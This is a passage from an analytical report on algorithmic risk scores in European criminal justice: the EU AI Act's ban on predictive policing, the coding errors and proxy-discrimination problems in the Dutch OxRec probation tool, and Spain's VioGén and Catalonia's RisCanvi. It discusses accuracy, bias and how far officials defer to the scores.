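The Act fills one gap in the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 of the Directive concerns decisions, so it fits police lists poorly. The Act's ban applies to the prediction itself, before police act on it. A European police force that used AI to list young people as likely offenders from profiles alone would break the law even if its officers used their own judgment about whether to act on the list.

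The ban does not cover points systems that are not AI, though the Directive may still apply if nobody reviews the resulting decisions. The Commission stresses that the Directive's prohibition on discriminatory profiling still applies where the ban does not. Unlike the ban, that prohibition requires proof of discrimination.

Place-based prediction can fall outside both laws, even when its developers use sensitive information about residents. Ferris and Lyall describe a Spanish police system that divided Madrid's residents by nationality and calculated how much patrol time each group should receive. France's Gendarmerie, a national police force, used a burglary and car theft model called PAVED that drew on nationality, immigration and income data. A source told the researchers that officers used its hot spots to persuade prosecutors to authorise identity checks. Neither system scored individuals,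 so the ban would not cover them. A claimant would have to rely on discrimination law, and would first have to find out which data the police had used.

### Should the ban be complete?

The original proposal for the Act did not ban predictive policing, and on 1 March 2022 civil society groups published a letter asking for a ban, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society*. Two months later, EDRi's *Prohibit predictive and profiling AI systems in law enforcement and criminal justice* (2022) proposed wording that covered places as well as people. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a stronger ban than the one that became law. In *Artificial intelligence (AI), data and criminal justice*, Fair Trials, which campaigns on criminal justice, describes the final version as an important step forward but only a partial ban.

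In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly asked for exemptions from the Act's restrictions. Statewatch reports that France led the governments that worked to weaken the safeguards, and that an informal network of senior officers, the European Clearing Board, lobbied out of public view. According to an internal document, this lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including exceptions to the duty to publish which systems police use.

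Police defend predictive tools partly on grounds of money and partly on grounds of prevention. Patrick Perrot, who coordinates AI for the French Gendarmerie, argues that scientific modelling lets police anticipate crime and not just react to it. The Commission accepts that prediction can help forces with scarce resources but warns that it may reinforce bias and overlook individual circumstances. The tools' record supports the police case less well than these arguments do, and the Gendarmerie has stopped using both PAVED and PredVol, its model for car thefts.

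Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for a much wider ban than the AI Act's. It would cover law enforcement, migration and social security, include systems with hand-written rules, and apply even when humans make the final decision. Amnesty argues that the data needed to predict crime accurately do not exist and never will, so developers use substitutes that reflect past discrimination, such as rearrest in place of reoffending. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) quotes the report's claim that human behaviour is "inherently indeterminable".

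The argument about substitutes is strong, and the Broward County data show the problem clearly. But the claim that prediction is impossible overstates the evidence, because COMPAS did better than chance.

The case for a complete ban also depends on what would replace the score. A judge at a bail hearing has to predict the defendant's behaviour with or without software, so a ban would leave only the judge's own estimate. By contrast, no one has to keep a list of young people who might commit robbery. If a city abolishes the list, police can go back to investigating crimes, and social workers can still help families who ask. The Act roughly follows this distinction, giving people without a known link to a crime more protection than defendants and prisoners. It is weakest for the large group in between, people with old arrests or police contacts that a force could present as verifiable facts.

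### Enforcement

Violations of the ban can be fined up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented because it depends largely on national regulators. Each member state also decides how far regulators can fine public authorities, so a software company may face a greater risk of fines than the police force that buys its product. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains on its *Prohibited practices* page that the ban requires a case-by-case assessment, which leaves a police force uncertain whether its system is banned until someone examines it.

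People scored by a banned system can complain to a national authority, but Ferris and Lyall note that the Act does not require the authority to give them a remedy. They would first need to know that they were scored, which is unlikely when the register is closed. Systems have also come under pressure from outside the Act. In November 2025, Sweden suspended a system for detecting benefit fraud after investigations found that it wrongly singled out marginalised groups, Computer Weekly reports. In the Netherlands, the justice ministry told the probation service to adjust or stop using OxRec, a reoffending score that the Commission's guidelines had cited as an example of crime prediction.

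## OxRec: a Dutch probation score measured against both tests

Dutch probation officers began using OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in 2018. Staff at the three Dutch probation organisations (a national service, a branch of the Salvation Army and a foundation for offenders with addictions) filled it in about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. They use the result in advice to prosecutors, courts and prisons on how likely someone is to reoffend and which conditions, such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain place, would reduce the risk. Civil servants acknowledged in an internal briefing, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), that this advice influences whether a suspect stays in custody before trial and what sentence a court imposes.

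In February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security published its first investigation of algorithms, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("risky use of algorithms"). Its staff read the source code as well as the manuals, and found that the software had contained errors since it went into use. They also found that the probation organisations had never justified two inputs that probably stand in for ethnic origin, and had not taught officers enough about the score for them to judge when to distrust it.

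### What goes in and what comes out

The Dutch version of OxRec uses thirteen facts: sex, age, length of detention, whether the current offence is violent, any earlier conviction for violence, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. The software gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights. In the calculation for violent reoffending, misusing drugs adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364.

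Researchers at Oxford derived the weights in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used Cox regression, a method that the statistician David Cox developed in the 1970s to estimate patients' chances of survival. A model of this type turns the total, *s*, into a probability:

$$p = 1 - S_0^{\,e^{s}}$$

Here *S*₀ is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend during the period. Suppose it is 0.55 for people who have been in detention and 0.65 for people who have not. A total of 0.3 then means a 55% chance of reoffending for someone who has been in detention and a 44% chance for someone who has not.

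The officer sees four percentages, which give the probability of any new offence and of a violent one within one year and within two. The software also labels the risk for each type of offence. For any new offence, the label is "low" below 30%, "medium" from 30% to 50% and "high" above that, so the former detainee in the example is "high" and the other person "medium". For violent offences, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

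### Three mistakes in the code

OxRec has separate formulas for people who have been in detention and people who have not, because their reoffending rates differ. Nearly half of former prisoners come into contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people who did community service or were under probation supervision, according to the Dutch public broadcaster report *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (EenVandaag, 2026). The Dutch software swapped the two formulas. With the swap, the former detainee in the example would have received 44% and "medium", and the person with no time in detention 55% and "high".

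The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. The swap then gave these people the correct formula, the one for detainees, so the two mistakes cancelled out. The remaining error was the weight for drug misuse in the calculation for any new offence, which was 0.512 instead of 0.571. On its own this had little effect, and would have lowered a risk of 50% to about 48%.

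These errors went unnoticed for seven years, even though the formula and its weights were public. A lawyer with a client's thirteen answers could in principle have recalculated the percentage and seen that the probation report was wrong. But publishing the formula exposes errors only if someone does the calculation, and the probation organisations' own software tests were not good enough to catch them.

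### How many people got the wrong label

To estimate the effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did.

| Label from the Dutch software | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
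| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The software underestimated the risk of any new offence in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. Where it overestimated the risk, the average error was 6.2 points, and some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent offences averaged about one point, because the formulas for detainees and others differ less for those offences. The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that cite an OxRec estimate, and all of them cite the estimate for any new offence.

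The swap made former detainees look safer than they were, which may have put the public at risk. It made people who had not been in detention, including suspects not yet convicted, look more dangerous than they were, which may have led to stricter conditions or custody.

The simulation counted every combination once, however rare it is in practice. Half of the simulated people are women, for example, and half misuse drugs. The share of wrong labels among real suspects and offenders could be higher or lower than 21%, so multiplying 21% by 43,500 does not show that about 9,000 people a year got the wrong label. The inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), comes close to making this mistake when it puts the share of wrongly assessed recommendations at about a quarter. The 21% also includes the effect of two inputs that the Dutch version left out on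 purpose, one of them to avoid discrimination.

Nobody knows how many sentences would have been different. The inspectorate did not examine how the scores affected individual advice, and the government considers this impossible to reconstruct because every recommendation also rested on an officer's judgement. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a written exchange with parliament, State Secretary Van Bruggen answered "no" when asked whether anyone had demonstrably received too heavy a punishment because of the algorithm. That answer offers little reassurance because the effects cannot be traced.

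### A Swedish model for Dutch suspects

Even without the mistakes in its code, OxRec would have been a poor fit for its Dutch users. The Swedish records run from 2001 to 2009 and cover only people who had been in prison, whereas the Dutch organisations also score people who have never been detained and suspects awaiting trial. Before the launch, the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC, which is 0.5 for a coin toss, was 0.75 in Sweden but 0.68 in the Netherlands, about the same as for COMPAS in Broward County. In the Dutch test, OxRec also greatly overestimated reoffending, so the developers scaled everyone's estimate down by the same factor without recalculating the weights.

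The Dutch definitions also differ from the Swedish ones for eleven of the thirteen inputs. In Sweden, for example, someone counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count voluntary work and looking after children.

The original tool also used information on severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The developers had no Dutch data on this, so the Dutch version scores everyone as if they had no such illness. The score is therefore too low for people who have one, and officers cannot enter the information.

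### How a neighbourhood can stand in for ethnic origin

The Dutch version also leaves out migration background, which the probation organisations dropped before the launch because scoring people by ethnic origin would have violated Article 1 of the Dutch constitution. Instead, the software gives everyone 30.75% of the weight that the Swedish model attached to a migration background, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had one. This removed direct discrimination, but the neighbourhood score and income remained as inputs.

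In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in a Dutch law journal that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because some districts have a large share of residents with a migration background. The probation organisations replied that the Dutch version does not ask about ethnicity. The minister for legal protection told parliament that the neighbourhood score selects people by socio-economic status, not by race, ethnicity, religion or origin. Both replies addressed direct discrimination, but Van Dijck's objection concerned indirect discrimination, and neither the probation organisations nor the minister explained why the neighbourhood score would not be a proxy for ethnicity.

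The probation organisations made a better argument in an article with Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers. They said that the neighbourhood score changes the estimated probability by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. An invented example shows why even that can matter. Suppose that 60% of suspects with a migration background and 20% of other suspects live in a low-scoring neighbourhood, and that such an address adds two points. The average estimate then rises by 1.2 points in the first group and 0.4 in the second, a difference that seems small.

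But officers and judges also see the labels. Suppose that, before the address is counted, 5% of the people in each group are less than two points below the next label. Counting the address would then move 30 in every 1,000 suspects with a migration background up a label, and 10 in every 1,000 others. Most people's labels would stay the same, but suspects with a migration background would be three times as likely to get a worse label because of where they live.

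The claim of a minimal effect also makes the neighbourhood score harder to justify. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Its framework for risk profiling, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025), updates a version from 2021. The interior ministry's letter to parliament, *Racisme en Discriminatie* (2025), explains the background: a series of reports about discrimination by government risk profiles. The institute wrote the framework for authorities that check whether people follow the rules, but told the inspectorate that it also applies to OxRec. An authority that uses a likely proxy must, among other things:

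- show that the variable substantially improves the quality of the profile;
- monitor that quality continuously;
- show that no reasonable alternative is available;
- keep the use proportionate, with benefits that outweigh the harm to individuals and society.

A variable that shifts estimates by no more than two points probably fails the requirement of substantial improvement. Nobody had measured what income adds or compared OxRec's accuracy with and without the two variables. In the five years after Van Dijck's article, the probation organisations carried out neither a human rights assessment nor a study of ethnic profiling. They also lacked the data protection impact assessment that the inspectorate considered mandatory for profiling under the GDPR.

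The inspectorate concluded that the current use of OxRec is prohibited, which is a firm conclusion given that no published figures show how OxRec scores differ by ethnic origin. A court would probably want such figures before asking the state for a justification, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *D.H.* But the probation organisations were responsible for collecting them, and a claimant could hardly have done so alone. The probation organisations are in a similar position to Canada's prison service in *Ewert*.

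### Why retraining could make the proxies stronger

The inspectorate recommends retraining OxRec regularly on data that match its use. This would probably improve its accuracy, but it could make discrimination worse. Cox regression adjusts each variable's weight for the other variables in the model. Because the Swedish model included migration background, its weights for neighbourhood and income roughly describe the difference these make between people with the same background. If developers retrained the model without migration background, and migration background was still related to recorded reoffending, the weights for neighbourhood and income would pick up part of that relationship and so partly reflect ethnic origin.

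One way to avoid this is to include migration background when calculating the weights and then give everyone the same value for it when scoring. The Dutch version does roughly this, but the inspectorate counts the equal value as a source of error in individual predictions. Both views make sense, because the equal value makes each prediction less faithful to the original model but also keeps ethnic origin from counting against anyone directly. The developers could compare the accuracy of several versions and their effects on each group, but they would need data on migration background.

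### The score arrives just before the verdict

OxRec is only one part of the assessment. Officers talk to the person and often to people around them, then fill in the RISC, a structured questionnaire covering nine areas such as housing, money, friends, addiction and attitude. The probation organisations describe OxRec as a "mirror" for the officer's own judgement and a guard against gut feeling. They can cite research showing that combining professional judgement with a statistical tool can work better than judgement alone. Officers also seldom hear whether the people they assessed reoffended, so they have few chances to learn from their mistakes.

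In practice the software pushed officers towards the score. They had to complete OxRec for every suspect or offender, and the software automatically added the percentages and labels to the report. OxRec was the last step before the screen that asked for the officer's own conclusion. The inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring, in which someone who has just seen a number stays close to it. Officers could depart from the score but had to give reasons.

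According to the training material, OxRec should only support officers' judgement, yet a podcast from the probation academy described that judgement as being as reliable as tossing a coin. In one example from the podcast, OxRec gave a "low" rating where the officer thought "medium", and the officer could check whether the score was just one or two points short of "medium" and adjust their judgement accordingly. This would have been poor advice even if the software had worked, because no model of this kind is accurate to one or two points. With average errors of about five points, the distance to the boundary meant almost nothing.

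Officers' final verdicts matched OxRec's label in 78% of cases in 2023 and 2024. The rate was 82.1% for three other tools that officers use with men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. As in Dane County's bail trial, agreement alone does not show how much the scores changed the verdicts. A 2021 study by VU Amsterdam found that OxRec and criminal history had the most influence on the final verdict. OxRec was not decisive overall, but it was the most important factor in verdicts on violent reoffending.

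The inspectorate interviewed only five officers. They said OxRec counted as much as their own estimate, saved them some thinking and writing, and could settle a doubtful case. Some also said they still had to justify their conclusions fully and could disagree with the score.

Officers did not learn enough about how OxRec works to know when it was likely to be wrong. An officer who did not know that the tool ignores psychosis, for example, might think that the score already accounted for a man's illness and see no reason to raise the estimate. The software did not show the weights either, so officers could not see which answers had produced a high score.

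Even well-trained officers would have struggled to spot the swapped formulas, because a score that is five points too low looks normal in a single file. The errors were visible only across many cases. The probation organisations might have found a sign of the swap if they had checked whether officers tended to rate former detainees higher than OxRec did and other people lower.

### What the Dutch data protection authority asks for

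In advice on Article 22 of the GDPR, the Dutch data protection authority accepted that public authorities may use algorithms to select people as risks without a specific law, on two conditions (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The public authority must investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination in advance and reassess it periodically, and people may face significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention. The regulator repeated these conditions in an August 2025 letter to the tax administration and added that the selection may not automatically have other significant effects (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Probation advice differs from choosing whom to check for fraud, but OxRec would have failed the discrimination condition whatever probation officers did.

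In July 2025 the regulator published guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention in automated* reports that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, and must know enough about AI. The interface should present data in context and counter automation bias, and the review must come at a suitable point in the process. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, which covers an earlier draft, reports that reviewers must have the authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when necessary. The regulator warned that an organisation's culture can prevent reviewers from doing so even when they have the formal authority.

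Probation officers reviewed cases broadly, since the nine areas of the RISC go far beyond OxRec's thirteen inputs, and they had the formal authority. But they knew too little about the tool, the screens were in the wrong order, and the training culture disparaged their judgement. An inexpensive remedy, proposed for bail decisions, is to have officers reach a provisional verdict before they see the score.

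That would not prevent unequal treatment by the officers themselves. Respondents to the regulator's consultation, summarised in *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), asked it to mention selective automation bias, in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group but relies on human insight for another. The experiments on bail scores found a similar pattern. The inspectorate did not break down the 78% by group.

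### Banned, high-risk or not AI at all?

The inspectorate classed OxRec as high-risk under the AI Act rather than prohibited, because the officer's final estimate does not rest solely on profiling. It wrote that OxRec at first sight fits the Act's description of a prohibited system, since the tool predicts offending on the basis of profiling. Most of the duties for high-risk systems will apply to OxRec from August 2030.

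This conclusion depends on the officers' contribution, which the inspectorate had doubts about. It is convincing in a typical case, where the officer has a criminal file and has interviewed the person, but less so where an officer was unsure and let the score decide. When a suspect denies the charge, the officer also has fewer of the verifiable facts that the Commission's guidelines call for than when a court has convicted the person.

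The probation organisations argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. That argument is weak because the Act's definition says an AI system *may* adapt after deployment, not that it must. The harder question is whether OxRec "infers" how to produce its output. The inspectorate thought it does, because the Cox regression learned the weights from records labelled with the outcome, as in supervised machine learning. It reached the opposite conclusion about the three tools for sexual offences because people devised their scoring rules.

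In the law journal article *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) find this reasoning plausible for OxRec but not beyond dispute. In classical statistics, a researcher decides which factors count and how they combine, and the computer only estimates their weights. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified, such as a separate risk group of young suspects with many convictions. On a narrow reading of "infers", only systems that can do this would be AI.

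But the professors also show that the line between statistics and machine learning is blurry. Computer scientists usually describe naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, as machine learning, although it too only estimates weights within a fixed structure. Methodologists tend to say that statistics is for explaining relationships and machine learning is for predicting new cases. OxRec makes predictions, and "predictions" are among the outputs the Act names.

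Bijlsma and colleagues are less persuaded by the inspectorate's treatment of the other three tools. Those tools are also based on statistical research, and the Act's exception for rules made entirely by people seems meant for simpler software, such as a database filter. Oddly, only OxRec would have to meet the Act's requirements, even though officers follow the other three tools more often and two of them have no known validation on Dutch offenders.

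The EU Court of Justice will have to choose between a broad and a narrow definition. A broad one could bring everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act. A narrow one would exclude scores that help decide whether someone goes to prison, although the Act lists predicting reoffending as a high-risk use.

### The pause

The inspectorate told the boards of the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, they would have produced roughly 25,000 more scores in that time. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), Van Bruggen defended the delay, saying the organisations needed time to agree on new working methods because so many officers used the tool. The inspectorate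 had recommended fixing every fault as soon as possible, or suspending OxRec if that would take too long.

The ministry's response to the report, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), mentions some changes to the software but specifies only the correction of the swap. If the organisations did not also change the six-month rule, the correction would have created a new error, because people detained for less than six months had been getting the right formula by accident and would now get the wrong one. The ministry promised a full check of the software before anyone uses OxRec again.

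Officers now give advice without the score, and a colleague checks their work. The tools for sexual offences remain in use. The probation organisations have commissioned a data protection impact assessment and accepted all the inspectorate's recommendations, and they intend to bring OxRec back after making the improvements. They will remove neighbourhood and income only if they find that distinguishing between people on those grounds is unjustified. Van Bruggen agreed with a member of parliament that ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. That is true, but it does not justify using them unless someone shows how much accuracy they add.

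During the pause, the organisations could also collect evidence they never had. They could calculate corrected scores without showing them to officers, and compare them with the verdicts officers reach on their own. Two years later they could see which had predicted better, and whether unaided judgement is no better than chance. The ministry has not announced such a study. It promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026, but none appeared to have been published by early December.

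## VioGén and RisCanvi: Spanish scores that officials rarely change

Spanish officials agree with their risk scores far more often than Dutch probation officers, who reached the same verdict as OxRec in 78% of cases. When a woman reports a violent partner, VioGén rates the danger that he will attack her again. Police officers keep its rating in about 95% of cases, according to a 2024 report in The New York Times and a 2022 audit by Eticas, a group that investigates algorithms. La Vanguardia reported in December 2021 that staff in Catalonia's prisons changed the result of RisCanvi, a score used in decisions on leave and parole, in only 3.2% of cases. Both systems remain in use.

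### From a police report to a level of protection

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007. By January 2025, police had used it to assess more than 831,500 women, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol officers now follow. In October 2026 the system held 106,972 active cases, according to elDiario.es's *El Sistema VioGén cuenta con 949 casos activos* (2026). *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) had put the usual number at about 60,000.

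An officer, not the woman, fills in a questionnaire, marking each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. The indicators concern the violence, the man, the woman's circumstances and any children. Officers should check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents. The software combines the answers into one of four risk levels before she leaves the police station. It does not learn from new cases, and its cut-offs stay fixed. Each level adds compulsory measures to those for the levels below it.

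| Level | Police reassess within | Main measures for the woman | Main measures for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 | Round-the-clock phone numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Officers ask him to hand over any licensed guns |
| Medium | 30 days | Interview, occasional surveillance of her home and workplace, escorts to court if needed | Checks that he obeys court orders |
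| High | 7 days | Discussion of moving elsewhere if police have not found him | Frequent monitoring, and a request to prosecutors for a tracking device |
| Extreme | 72 hours | Permanent police protection | Intensive control of his movements |

Police must tell the woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it, whereas people on the Chicago and London lists did not learn theirs. The judge and prosecutor receive a report with the questionnaire answers, and the system flags cases it rates as potentially lethal.

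The protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished a fifth level, *no apreciado* (no risk detected). The ministry said it dropped the label because some women who received it were later seriously attacked by their partners. Nobody should now read the lowest level as a finding of safety, though the measures for it still begin with the information and support available to any citizen.

### A score that officers can only raise

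An officer who knows something the questionnaire does not cover may raise the risk level but not lower it. This rule fits the harm, because a level that is too low can lead to a woman's death, while one that is too high takes up police time and subjects a man to more surveillance than he deserves. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) treats the power to raise the score as the safeguard against ambiguous questions and badly timed interviews.

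The rule also limits officers' control, because an officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it until the next reassessment. Yet the ministry's protocol calls the questionnaire "semi-actuarial", meaning that professionals can change the result, and says the officer makes the final decision, whether or not they agree with the system. The man affected could argue that, at least for those days, the surveillance rests on automated processing alone. The state could answer that officers chose the answers and may redo the questionnaire for up to 72 hours, and that a judge decides on any restraining order.

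This rule also makes the 95% figure hard to interpret. If officers disagree with 10 scores in every 100 and think five of those 10 are too high, the records will show only five overrides. Officers can also change the level without an override, by marking a doubtful indicator as present when they redo the form. Only the last version goes to the court.

### What would distinguish an accurate tool from a rubber stamp?

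Imagine two police stations that each assess 1,000 women and leave the score unchanged in 950 cases. The figures below are invented.

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own estimate, recorded before seeing the score, matches it | 93% | 70% |
| Officer's final level matches the score | 95% | 95% |
| Planted errors that officers catch in test files | 8 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| New attacks among women left at "low" | 8% | 8% |
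| New attacks among women whom officers raised from "low" | 20% | 8% |

Officers at station A mostly agree with the score because they would have reached the same level themselves. At station B they abandon their own estimate in about a quarter of cases, and they miss most of the errors. The first three rows are the best evidence, since the last one could mean either that station B's officers raised the wrong cases or that the extra protection prevented attacks.

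Neither the ministry nor the Catalan government appears to have published figures like these, but there is indirect evidence for RisCanvi. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who studies the tool, writes in his research profile that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If prison staff would have been stricter on their own, yet change only 3.2% of results, the score must be influencing many of their decisions. That suggests they defer to it, though the experts may have been less strict with real prisoners than in research.

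Deference can still improve decisions. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and lay people to predict reoffending using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Both groups predicted better after seeing its estimate. Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, objects that both Spanish tools weaken officials' capacity to decide, and calls for a "reserve of humanity" in public decisions. Whether officials are losing that capacity depends on their judgement before they see the score, which is the first row of the table.

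### Women killed after a low score

In October 2016 Stefany González Escarraman's husband stabbed her to death near Seville, about a month after she had reported him for beating her. VioGén had rated her at the lowest risk level, and a judge had refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's clean record. In September 2020 Spain's National High Court ordered the interior ministry to pay her family €180,000 for failing to assess the danger properly and protect her, even though officers had followed the score.

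The New York Times described a similar case from 2022, in which police near Madrid rated the risk to Lobna Hemid as low and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The newspaper also reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated as at negligible or low risk.

It is alarming that 55 of the 98 women killed had been rated low, but this does not show that the score is useless. Suppose that police rate 850 of every 1,000 women "low", 140 "medium" and 10 higher, and that 8%, 20% and 40% of these groups, respectively, are attacked again. The score ranks the groups correctly, yet 68 of the 100 women attacked were rated low, because most women are rated low. A fair test would compare the share of killed women rated low with the share of all women rated low. If the share among all women is much higher, the score does help identify women at greater risk, though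 the cut-offs for higher ratings may still be too high.

The validation studies suggest moderate accuracy. In 2016 López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and Andrés-Pueyo followed 407 women and reported an AUC of 0.71 for new attacks within three months, about the same as for COMPAS. The form identified 85% of the women who were attacked again and wrongly flagged 46% of those who were not. López-Ossorio and González-Álvarez also wrote the ministry's own account of the forms, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, with Muñoz Rivas. They know the tool well, but they were not independent, and 407 women is a small sample for an outcome as rare as a serious attack.

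Many killings could not have been prevented by any risk score. AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026) reports that 34 of the 47 women killed by partners or former partners up to late November 2026 had no earlier complaint on record. A better questionnaire could have helped at most the other 13. Elia's *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026) reports that eight victims had restraining orders in force when they died. In those cases the authorities had recognised the danger but failed to contain it.

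### The ministry's case for scoring

Without a common questionnaire, a woman's protection would depend on which officer was on duty. More than 31,000 VioGén users must ask about the same indicators, and the system ties each risk level to measures that police must carry out and sets deadlines for reassessing the case. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* also stresses that police, courts, prisons and support services share the same file. A court can later examine a VioGén assessment in a way that it could not examine an officer's hunch.

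Repeat attacks have fallen from about 40% of cases to 15% since 2007, according to government figures quoted by The New York Times. Police and courts also made many other changes in those years, and there is no comparison group, so VioGén's contribution to the fall is unknown. The argument for consistency does not depend on these figures, but it is a stronger reason to use the questionnaire than to accept its result in 95% of cases.

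### Discrimination through too little protection

VioGén would disadvantage a group by underestimating the danger its members face, so the false negative rate matters most, whereas COMPAS or a police list disadvantages a group by giving it too many high scores. For example, if 15% of Spanish women who are attacked again had a low score, and 30% of migrant women who are attacked again did, migrant women who needed protection would be twice as likely to go without it.

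European human rights law covers this harm. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state's failure to protect women from domestic violence can be discrimination even if nobody intended it. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), it required authorities to make an "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive" assessment of the risk. A state could use a tool like VioGén to meet that duty, but officers who merely accept the result may not be making the comprehensive assessment the court requires.

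The risk of unequal protection begins with the interview. A woman who speaks little Spanish may leave more indicators marked "unknown", and if an unknown indicator adds nothing to the score, her risk level will be too low. The protocol tells officers to provide language help and to keep unknown answers to a minimum. If a foreign victim has no residence papers, it also requires them to record this and notify the office that handles immigration penalties. That office must wait until the criminal case ends, and officers must tell her that she can apply for a residence permit. But a woman who fears deportation still has a reason to stay away from the police, and if she does, she gets no score.

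Eticas looked for such patterns in its 2022 audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors. It found that, among women who were later killed, those without children had received lower scores than mothers. The ministry had declined to open the system to the auditors, so they relied on interviews with 31 women and court data about killings. Women who contact a support group are not a random sample, and data on killings cannot show what scores the thousands of women who survived received. The audit therefore justifies a proper test but cannot replace one. The ministry has the answers, risk levels and later complaints for every case, and could calculate false negative rates by nationality, age and motherhood.

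### RisCanvi and the prisoners it flags

In Catalonia the more common worry is that a score keeps people in prison who would not reoffend. RisCanvi has been in use since 2009 and, according to Eticas, covers self-harm, violence inside prison, breaking the terms of a sentence and violent crime. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), the formula combines 20 facts that cannot change, such as age at the first offence, with 23 that can, such as education, and sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Staff should repeat the assessment every six months, so prisoners can improve their scores, which they could hardly do if the scores depended mainly on past convictions. The formula learns from reoffending within five years of release, so its newest usable data are always at least five years old.

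The most quoted accuracy figures for RisCanvi come from a 2014 official report. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* gives a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. It explains the first figure as the share of flagged prisoners who reoffended, but sensitivity is the share of reoffenders who were flagged. Eticas seems to have made a similar mistake when it wrote that 42.7% of flagged prisoners did not reoffend, since 42.7% is 100% minus the specificity.

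If 110 of every 1,000 released prisoners commit a new violent crime, RisCanvi flags 85 of them and about 380 of the 890 who do not. About 82% of the flagged prisoners would then be false alarms, the same share La Vanguardia reported in 2021. A medium or high score may justify more treatment or closer supervision on leave, but it is weak evidence for refusing parole.

RisCanvi also misses some people who pose a risk. The Catalan newspaper Ara reported that two academics had found a mismatch between its predictions and violent incidents in prison, and recommended improving both the risk factors and the cut-offs. The Catalan justice department replied that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found "robust predictive capacity", comparable to international tools. Eticas and the human rights group Irídia reverse-engineered RisCanvi from outside in *Automating (In)Justice* and concluded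 that it "does not meet the required standards of reliability and fairness", as quoted by the Civic Tech Field Guide. The disagreement is partly about which standard to apply, because international tools are themselves only moderately accurate.

El Periódico (2021) reported that a research team led by Castillo had so far found no sign of bias in RisCanvi, while Gemma Galdón, the founder of Eticas, said that the tool could overestimate the danger posed by prisoners from disadvantaged groups. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo (2021), in *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning*, found that machine learning predicted slightly better than RisCanvi's formula but could easily introduce discrimination between Spanish and foreign prisoners, or between young and old. They were able to narrow the gaps in false positives between groups without making the same score mean different things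 for different groups.

Evidence on sex bias comes mainly from teenagers. Tolan and colleagues (2019) compared machine learning with a structured assessment by professionals in Catalan juvenile justice. The professionals' assessment was generally fair, while the models tended to disadvantage boys and foreigners. Among teenagers who did not reoffend, the models labelled foreigners high risk almost twice as often as Spaniards.

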